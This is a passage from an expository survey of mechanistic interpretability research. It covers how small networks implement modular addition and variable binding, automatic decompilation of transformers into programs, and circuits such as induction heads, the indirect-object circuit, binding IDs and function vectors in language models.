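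The Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point midway between a and b. In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is (−0.56, −0.70). The numbers 3 and 6 also add up to 9, and their midpoint is (−0.14, −0.17). Both midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, as do those of all other pairs whose sum is 2 modulo 7. The network therefore only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for each candidate is approximately

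|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 3 and 6. A Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should therefore have a weaker signal for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention. When they kept only one circle of its embedding at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75 per cent. With one circle, the network answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with three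 circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

They then trained networks with different mixtures of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a larger share. All the networks in this comparison answered every test pair correctly, so their answers did not show which algorithm they used.

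Most of the trained networks fitted neither description. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the share in deeper networks was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

### One algorithm or two

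In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the division into Clock and Pizza networks. They examined one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had classed as a Clock, grouping its neurons by frequency and looking at their values just before ReLU. In the group they plotted, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a disc of midpoints, as in a Pizza network. They also trained hundreds of new networks and found nearly the same result with learned attention as with constant attention.

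They also proved why this should happen. If each neuron receives the sum of two waves, one depending on a and the other on b, a group of neurons can form only a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), not the single circle of summed angles that the Clock requires at this stage. They conclude that the Clock could exist in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

This criticism doesn't invalidate Nanda and colleagues' ablations. Those experiments mainly tested what the MLP neurons represent after ReLU and how the logits depend on it, and the Pizza algorithm also produces the cosine and sine of the summed angle by that point. The dispute is about how the network computes these values, and an account can be wrong about that earlier step even if it passes strict tests of the later ones.

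McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for a description that covers both cases. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Trained networks appear to do something similar with approximate groups of answers. In the table above, each k gives positive scores to a group of three answers, and only 2 is in all three groups: 1, 2 and 3 for k = 1; 2, 5 and 6 for k = 2; and 0, 2 and 4 for k = 3.

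This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network uses will grow with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved that a randomly chosen set of frequencies growing at that rate is enough to give a good margin between right and wrong answers. The number of frequencies in trained transformers and deeper MLPs did grow at about that rate, but networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency.

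McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two implementations of one search algorithm that store their data differently. The comparison is fair, but the shared description is enough for only some predictions. It predicts how many frequencies a network will need, but not that the inputs 3 and 6 will give a weaker signal than 5 and 4. Predicting that requires the more detailed Pizza formula.

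He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the outputs of unreliable neurons combine into a reliable answer. They studied networks with a single hidden layer and no attention, most of them trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency and adds a noisy contribution to the score of every candidate answer. The neurons' waves start at evenly spread points, so most of the noise cancels in the total. In the version with squared activations that they analysed mathematically, the remaining noise raises the scores of 2a and 2b, though they stay below the score of a + b.

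He et al. also proved that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate. The variables a researcher later finds in a network therefore depend partly on its random starting weights, even when the general method does not.

### Following a chain of variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on a task that, unlike modular addition, has variables in the programmer's sense of names with values attached. Each input is a 17-line program. The first 16 lines each assign a digit or an earlier variable to a variable, and the last names the variable whose value the model must give. For example, if a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8, which takes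 three steps to trace. These chains of assignments are up to four steps long, and every program also contains irrelevant assignments.

Training went through three phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | About 12 per cent | The answer is a digit |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56 per cent | Choose the digit on line 1, or sometimes line 2 |
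| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99 per cent | Follow the chain |

The heuristic in the second phase worked so often because Wu and colleagues favoured long chains when generating the programs, and long chains tend to begin near the top.

To find the mechanism in the final model, Wu and colleagues patched in activations from a copy of the program with a different digit at the start of the chain, and noted where this made the model output the new digit. For most programs, these locations followed the chain. In the example, the value moves from the 8 to the b on the right of q = b, then to the q on the right of z = q, and finally to the end of the last line.

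Each move happens in later layers than the one before. Heads in layers 6 and 7 carry out the first move, and heads in layers 7 to 9 carry out the second and third. Three heads in layer 11 deliver the value to the output position. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third moves, which suggests that the model reuses an operation for different moves. Since each move needs later layers, the model's fixed depth limits how long a chain it can follow. The evidence is weaker for four-step chains, where patching could not trace the value past the second assignment.

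The digits and the variable names occupy separate parts of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87 per cent. These two sets of directions come close to variables as defined earlier, since one can change the digit without changing the name.

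The final model still uses the line-1 heuristic. When the answer is on the first line of a program with a chain of two or more steps, an early layer sends the digit straight to the end of the program. The general mechanism overrides this shortcut when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The line-2 heuristic was active only early in training. A short program that follows the chain would match the model's answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but it would misdescribe how the model reaches many of them. Keeping the line-1 heuristic also distinguishes this model from the modular addition network, which removed most of what it had memorised once it had a general method.

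### Deep learning as program synthesis

Findings like these have encouraged the much broader claim that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. Its supporters point out that linear regression can find only linear relationships, because its user chose that form in advance, while a large neural network can represent almost anything a computer can calculate efficiently. They argue that a search through so many possibilities should fail unless something favours good candidates. Yet training regularly finds solutions that work on new inputs, and some of these are compact algorithms.

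Supporters suggest that training is inherently biased towards simple programs. This would make training a practical approximation to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts using every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. They present this as a hypothesis that has yet to be stated formally.

Critics reply that calling a fitted curve a program adds little. Every program computes a function, so one can describe any method that fits functions to data as a search for programs. They also object to the name "program synthesis", because it already refers to an established field whose methods include trying one program after another.

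Supporters answer that networks contain algorithms built from reusable parts, which fitting a polynomial does not produce. This version of the claim is better because evidence can count against it. It is also closer to the view of one critic, who would expect networks to be about as modular as living things, with many distinct parts but also many fragile connections between them, and their solutions to be fairly simple but not the simplest possible. The small networks described here fit that expectation well. One has several imperfect copies of the same algorithm, and another has a shortcut alongside its general method.

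### From one task to many

Researchers chose modular addition and variable assignment for these small networks because both tasks have short, exact solutions. Finding such a solution in a small network gives little evidence about how a language model trained on all kinds of text performs tasks like summarising a letter, for which nobody knows a short algorithm.

Testing is also much easier with small tasks. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on every possible input, which is infeasible for a language model. Their network only did addition, so they did not have to separate the components for addition from those for other tasks.

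A language model does not necessarily use the algorithm found in a small network for the same task. Zhong and colleagues changed the internal pattern by adjusting the attention while keeping the training data fixed, so finding out how language models do arithmetic requires experiments on those models. The line-1 heuristic came from an accidental regularity in artificial data. Ordinary text contains far more such regularities, so a model trained on it has many more opportunities to learn and keep shortcuts.

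Finding algorithms by hand is slow. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual analysis to explain one layer that performs one task, and they concluded that larger models would need automated methods.

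## Extracting whole programs from small transformers automatically

Several research groups have built methods that turn a small trained network into code without anyone guessing the algorithm first. Each method can express only certain kinds of operation, so a failure to extract a program may come from the method rather than the network.

### Programs from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented a method called MIPS, which resembles the older extraction of automata from recurrent networks but produces short formulas instead of a table of states. It

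1. searches for the smallest recurrent network that solves a task perfectly on test data;
2. simplifies the weights, mostly through changes of coordinates that leave the outputs the same;
3. groups the network's state vectors into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers;
4. looks for the simplest formulas that describe how the labels change, and puts them in a Python loop.

In a network that added binary numbers, the state vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted program computes

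- output = 1 if carry + c + d is odd, and 0 otherwise
- new carry = 1 if carry + c + d is more than 1, and 0 otherwise.

The extracted code does ordinary column addition. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly. Testing could not have proved the same for the network.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. On one unsolved task, noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the table of state changes. A person could still see the formula behind the table, but the automatic search needed an exact fit and found nothing. On tasks that asked for the most frequent number so far, the network kept track using a continuous quantity, so it had no fixed list of states for MIPS to label. These networks may well have used simple algorithms that MIPS could not extract.

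### Rewriting a transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang and colleagues extract programs from small transformers with GPT-2's design and write them in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). A D-RASP program starts with *token* and *pos*, the counterparts of RASP's *tokens* and *indices*. It uses RASP's three kinds of instruction and adds a fourth, project, which turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens. Select gives graded scores instead of ones and zeros, and aggregate turns them into weights for its average. Real attention is also graded, so D-RASP can reproduce a transformer exactly.

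The first step is to rewrite the whole transformer in this language. The residual stream starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. When a head compares the streams at two positions, it multiplies the two sums, and the product splits into four terms, just as (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. These terms compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position, and each becomes a select instruction. The content that the head moves splits into a token part and a position part. Huang and colleagues prove that repeating this layer by layer gives a program with the same outputs as the transformer.

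The proof assumes that layer normalisation can be made linear without changing the model's behaviour; otherwise, the rewriting is not exact. A transformer applies layer normalisation before a component reads the stream, dividing the vector by a measure of how spread out its values are. That divisor depends on everything in the stream, so the contributions of the separate variables no longer simply add up. Huang and colleagues make the step linear by replacing the divisor with a fixed number.

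The resulting program becomes far too long to read as layers are added. In a model with four heads per layer, each head can move any variable that exists when its layer begins, so one variable becomes five: the original and four moved versions. If the MLP is treated as a separate operation on each variable, it adds a transformed version of each of the five, making ten. The two starting variables therefore grow to 20 after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four. Select instructions compare variables in pairs, so the four heads in the last layer alone need 4 × 2,000² = 16 million of them. The full program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

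### Pruning the program

The second step shortens the program by intervening on the model. Huang and colleagues never write out the full program. They first remove connections between whole heads and MLPs, then split the remaining connections into separate variables and remove some of these, and finally remove individual comparisons inside the attention heads. Each connection has a gate that can ablate it by replacing its signal with a learned constant. Training adjusts the gates to cut as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original model's.

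They then try to replace each remaining matrix or MLP with a simple named operation from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". This worked for 34 per cent of the select instructions in the published programs, 30 per cent of the project instructions and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest by studying a plot of the matrix or a sample of inputs and outputs.

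An extraction succeeds if the program matches the model's predictions at every position that counts, on at least 90 per cent of random inputs up to 150 tokens long.

### Copying a list

One model received a start marker, a list of distinct numbers and a separator, and had to repeat the list and then output an end marker. In words, the program extracted from it runs as follows:

1. Select, for each position, the position just before it.
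2. Copy the token found there into a new variable, *previous*.
3. Select the position where *previous* equals the current token. At the separator, select the position where *previous* is the start marker.
4. Copy the token at the selected position into another variable, *next*.
5. Give the token in *next* a high score as the output.
6. Give the end marker a constant score, which wins if no other token scores highly.

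For the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the first two lines produce:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *previous* | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

At the separator, line 3 selects the first column because *previous* is the start marker there, so the model outputs 14. With 14 as the current token, line 3 selects the column with 14 in the second row, under 23, so the next output is 23. In the same way, 23 leads to 6, and 6 leads to 9. The token 9 leads to the separator, which is not a number to copy, so the constant in line 6 determines the output and the model stops.

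Zhou and colleagues had proposed that a transformer could use this lookup to copy such a list. Language models also contain pairs of heads, called induction heads, that work like this. The extracted program matched the model on 94 per cent of inputs.

### Why a program covers every length

The copying program doesn't specify the length of the list. Circuits are usually less general, because researchers find them on prompts built from one template and often describe them as connections between particular positions. Since the number to look up could be anywhere in the list, a circuit for copying would need a connection from every position to the output, and a longer list would need more connections. The program covers every position with one aggregate instruction. It also specifies what each step computes, while a circuit only shows which components matter.

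The same program can also run in different parts of different networks. Huang and colleagues trained ten models to find the most frequent character in a string, changing only the random seed. Pruning left seven different graphs of connections, but all ten models yielded the same three-line program:

1. share = the average of *token* over all positions so far
2. score = share, for ordinary characters only
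3. prediction = softmax(score), which gives the highest probability to the highest score

On the string "babcb", with a marker at each end, the shares are 3/7 for b and 1/7 each for a and c, so the model answers b. The 56-line and 16,201,616-line programs both shrank to these three lines. Conversely, Sun and Toneva cite work showing that a single circuit can fit several algorithms.

Averages give only the share of each symbol, but some tasks seem to need counts. One model had to predict which symbols could come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Its program compares the brackets' shares with that of the start marker, which occurs exactly once. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share. After "((((", the share of opening brackets is 4/5 and the marker's share is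 1/5, so the two amounts are equal and the program does not allow a fifth opening bracket.

A program that does not use *pos* can in principle run on inputs of any length. Agreement between the program's outputs and the model's is untested beyond 150 tokens.

### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues tested the idea that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a short RASP program. They trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and, for each task, kept the model that did best on longer inputs.

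| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks in the "did not generalise" column were addition, parity and copying a string with repeated symbols, which theory predicts are all hard. The pattern also held between models trained on the same task. One model trained to count from one number to another generalised and yielded a program, while a second model did neither.

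This is good evidence that short programs exist inside many of these models. The method derives each program from the model's own weights, so the program shows where the model stores its variables as well as what it will output. But the method also refits some parts, including the layer normalisation constants and some of the MLPs, to match the model's outputs, which could hide small differences in how the network works. The 90 per cent threshold also leaves room for disagreement, and two of the published programs fell below it, to 80 and 86 per cent, after the swap to named operations.

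The link between generalising and yielding a program is also less consistent across random seeds. Ten models learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. All ten generalised, but only seven yielded programs. Another ten had to find the most frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings. None met the standard for generalisation, but programs could be extracted from two of them.

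A model's program can change during training while its performance stays the same. Partway through training, one of the copying models matched the current symbol and the previous one in two separate comparisons and added the scores. By the end, its MLP had merged three neighbouring symbols into a single variable, and the model compared that variable instead. Its accuracy was almost perfect at both points.

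### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues treat their failures to extract programs as evidence about transformers. They think a model that does not generalise probably relies on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. They tested this on six models that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor on longer inputs. When a program only had to match the model up to 50 tokens, they could extract one from three of the six. The other three still failed, with almost no matching outputs once layer normalisation was made linear. What those three models compute does not fit this method's format, even on inputs where they give the right answers.

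The five formal languages on which models generalised but extraction failed are harder to explain this way:

- strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row
- brackets nested at most three deep
- the letter a repeated a multiple of four times
- repetitions of "abab"
- strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0

All five models were perfect at every length tested, but all five extractions failed because fixing the layer normalisation constants changed the outputs too much. Models for brackets nested two, four and twelve deep did yield programs. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-four program would make it work for depth three, so a short program for the task exists. It is not known whether these models run a version of it that uses the division in layer normalisation. The first language is similarly simple, since it requires checking only the previous two symbols.

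The last language fits Huang and colleagues' view better. Like the similar last-symbol task described earlier, it has no C-RASP program. They suggest the model may have scored perfectly because the test strings were too easy. If so, the failed extraction reflected the model's ability more accurately than its test results did.

Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program when layer normalisation matters, but they think this is uncommon. When they pruned with the original layer normalisation instead, most of the failed models still needed a large share of their connections. This result is weak evidence about three of the five, which have a single layer with a single head and only 13 connections before pruning. A failure at the normalisation step is weak evidence that a model has no program, and five out of 14 is too many to ignore.

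### Transformers trained to become code

Another approach is to train a transformer that is easy to convert into a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) gave each component its own named variable to write to, and had each head learn which variables to read. A head can start out reading a mixture of several variables, but training gradually narrows the mixture to one. The finished network translates directly into Python.

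Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, used a similar design, the Discrete Transformer, in which every variable is a single number. Its heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small MLP combines two numbers. A search program then finds a formula for each MLP. For the larger of the current and previous numbers, the extracted code simplifies to

previous + ReLU(current − previous),

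which is the formula for the max network described at the start. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the model learned to solve the task with a head that copies the larger number. The architecture thus helps to decide which program training finds.

On 24 whole-number tasks from the MIPS benchmark, the Discrete Transformer produced perfect programs for 20 and MIPS for 21. The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. However, it requires a more limited network, which may need more layers for longer inputs if a task involves combining information from many positions.

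Forcing a network into discrete choices can also make it much worse at its task. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested Friedman and colleagues' design on nine tasks. At one point in training, an addition model whose choices were still mixtures of options got 90.5 per cent of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16 per cent right.

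Readable code did help Lee and colleagues find a mistake that testing had missed. One program, which had to count how often each number occurs in a list, was perfect on the test sample but answered 6 for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but could not output a 7, because no training example had required that answer. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven numbers, each with six possible values.

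Code can also be readable line by line without revealing the algorithm. Another program had to list the numbers in a sequence from most to least frequent. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 the answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. It correctly counted four 4s, but when choosing the second number, it multiplied that count by learned weights that lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4. Lee and colleagues could trace individual errors in this way, but they did not recover the program's general method for ranking numbers.

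## Operations, variables and functions found inside language models

The extraction methods above work on small transformers trained for a single task. In language models trained on ordinary text, researchers have mostly looked for individual operations, variables and functions. They usually test each one by predicting how an edit to the activations will change the output.

### Induction heads

The best-known operation is the lookup in the list-copying program. Elhage and colleagues found it in language models with two layers and no MLPs, and called the heads that perform it induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for it in 34 models of different sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. As in the list-copying program, this takes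 two heads. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about A to B's position. When A appears again, the induction head in a later layer matches it to the information at B's position, copies B and raises B's logit.

The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues test for it with random tokens. They give the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. They then check whether, at each token in the copy, a head attends to the token that came after it in the original and raises that next token's logit.

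An induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so a model should need at least two layers to form one. To test this, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is one measure of in-context learning. In models with two or more layers, this gap grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and showed little of this improvement. But they did improve when the team changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary.

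The operation also causes predictable mistakes. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Potter" does. While induction heads were forming, a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there, because it gave "Dursley" a higher probability.

In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. For large models, the evidence in 2022 was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in three larger models predicting synthetic sequences. Removing every induction head reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance, so some other mechanism did part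 of the task.

"Copy what came next" is also too narrow a description of some of these heads. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that meets the random-token definition but also helps with translation, by attending to the word that comes next in an earlier version of the sentence in another language. Another head matches by category. Each line of its prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the type of pairing determined the number that followed, as in "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one. They suspect that such heads perform the same lookup on more abstract features, but could not reverse-engineer them.

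There is also more than one way to build an induction head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a version in which the first head copies the position of the earlier A, and the second attends to the position after it.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model preferred the right name to the other one 99.3 per cent of the time. One simple method would be to find all the names, remove any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this method:

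| Class of head | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same job by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, read this information and steer the name movers away from "John" |
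| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names, but matter mainly when the regular name movers are disabled |

The name movers can copy either name, so the answer depends on the S-inhibition heads. These seem to pass on two variables: which name occurs twice, and where it first occurred. To test this, Wang and colleagues patched in the output of these heads from sentences in which one or both variables had the opposite value. The table gives the resulting logit differences, which are positive when the model prefers "Mary":

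| | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| **Original name** | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| **Swapped name** | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping both variables makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Swapping position has the larger effect, and the effects of the two swaps roughly add up, which suggests that the variables are separate. The position variable works like a pointer because it gives a name's location rather than the name itself.

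Wang and colleagues next replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three different names, leaving the MLPs in place. The average logit difference stayed at 87 per cent of its original value. A complete circuit should also behave like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. This circuit did so when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes of heads. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. Some components outside the circuit must therefore affect the output when certain heads are missing.

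An average can also hide what happens in individual sentences. The circuit explains the model's correct answers much better than its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the circuit produced the same name as the model in 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but in only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. In the rest of the sentences the model got wrong, the circuit gave the correct answer.

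Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the circuit was missing and restored 63 combinations of a head and a token position. This raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced on new sentences from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on the sentences the model got right fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3 per cent. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. Replacing that information with information about a snack, in sentences such as one where someone "gave a bone to" someone else, corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The three-step method does not refer to the object, so nobody could have predicted these errors from it.

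### Other prompt templates

Wang and colleagues used their description to design sentences that should cause the model to make errors. Before the part where John gives something away, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". Both names then occur twice, so removing the repeated names leaves nothing. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the ordinary sentences and 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The description correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause more errors, but it does not explain why the model was still right in most cases.

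In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on similar sentences and found that it did better than the full model. When "Mary" occurred twice, the circuit's logit difference was 2.72 and the model's was 2.12. When "Mary" occurred three times, the figures were 3.17 and 1.23.

The circuit's advantage came from the way researchers isolate it. In the original sentences only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes paths to the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". Researchers replace all other paths with averages, which hides the repeated "Mary" from the circuit and so reveals the answer. Nainani and colleagues added the corresponding paths from each extra "Mary", and the circuit then reached a little over three quarters of the model's logit difference. The new circuits used the same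 26 heads and the same operations, with 10 more connections for each extra "Mary".

The same head can also use different information in different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object was the first or second name. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, they fell into more groups, based on the wording of the sentence. One of GPT-2's name movers appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object is the second name, the head responds to a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". When the indirect object comes first, that signal would point to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence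 structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the groups. Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across four languages in the multilingual model mGPT, which reused components but often gave them language-specific signals.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement that is less sensitive to the template. Activations patched from one template could usually control agreement in another, and the circuit worked with new nouns and verbs. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, perhaps because its last components operate only directly after a noun phrase.

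In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the answer. But some of these heads do not attend to the two names, so they cannot be name movers of the same kind.

### Variables that link names to attributes

When a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand, a model has to keep track of who goes with which country. The pairs are new in each text, so the weights cannot store them. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model adds the same tag, or binding ID, to both members of a pair:

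- activations at "France" = vector for France + first country tag
- activations at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + second country tag

The activations at "Alice" and "Bob" each contain a tag that matches the tag on that person's country. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches hers.

If this is right, changing the tags should change the pairs without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second, so that Alice's tag now matched Thailand's. The model, LLaMA-30B, should then answer that she lives in Bangkok. Its accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the name tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets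 of tags should restore the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same size made almost no difference.

This is strong evidence for a variable in the sense used here, because the tag changes independently of the word it belongs to. The model can also reason with the changed pairs. In a harder task, the prompt listed a favourite colour for the resident of each city and asked which colour Alice likes. When the tags were swapped in this task too, LLaMA-65B answered mostly according to the new pairs.

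Tags from one task often work in another. With three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones taken from other kinds of text:

| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88 per cent |
| Sentences about favourite foods | 80 per cent |
| Sentences about coloured shapes | 71 per cent |
| Short biographies | 47 per cent |
| Random vectors | 31 per cent |

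Guessing would give 33 per cent.

The mechanism appeared only in sufficiently large models, and not in every task. In one multiple-choice task, the prompt listed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's activations at the end of the word "Negative" with those from a prompt that gave this option the letter A. This almost completely changed which letter the model gave, even though the word and its place in the list were the same in both prompts. Its tag should therefore have been the same, and the patch should have had no effect if the model was relying on tags. In this task, the model had stored the letter directly with the option.

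### Pointers

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models retrieve information about such pairs. They describe an operation called a lookback, which starts with two copies of the same reference information. One copy, the address, sits next to content the model may use later. The other, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will use that content. An attention head uses the pointer as its query and the address as its key, and copies the content to the pointer's position.

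Suppose a prompt describes Bob filling a bottle with beer and Carla then filling a cup with coffee, followed by a question about what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order of appearance. A first lookback uses the numbers for Carla and the cup to retrieve the drink's number, 2. A second lookback uses that number to retrieve the word "coffee".

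They tested this by replacing the last token's activations with those from another story, in which the right answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink. If these activations hold the answer itself, the model should answer "tea". If they hold a pointer to the first drink, it should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer in either story. In Llama-3-70B, patching at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer", while patching after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to turn the pointer into a word between layers 52 and 56. Merely disrupting the model would be very unlikely to produce "beer" so reliably.

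The main experiments used simple stories with two characters and two objects, and included only stories the model had answered correctly. With so few items, the model only had to distinguish the first from the second.

### Retrieval from longer lists

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) compares this retrieval by order, which it calls positional, with two alternatives. A lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question and outputs the word paired with it. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has to find.

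Patching can separate them because they store different variables. Suppose that one list says "Tom has the key, Ana has the map, Raj has the coin, Eve has the pen" and the prompt asks what Eve has. A second list begins "Raj has the map", and its prompt asks what Raj has. If a researcher patches the retrieval variable from the second prompt into the first, each mechanism predicts a different answer:

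| Mechanism | What the patched variable holds | Predicted answer in the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | First group | Key |
| Lexical | The group with Raj | Coin |
| Reflexive | Map | Map |

The reflexive mechanism fails if the word it points to is missing from the list. In longer lists, the positional mechanism becomes less reliable and the model relies more on the other two. A description based only on order worked well for the two-character stories, but it can predict the wrong result for the same edit in a longer list.

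### Function vectors

A prompt can specify a function by giving examples. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model should continue with "small". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looks for the activations that tell the model which function to apply. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, and average the output of each attention head.
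2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
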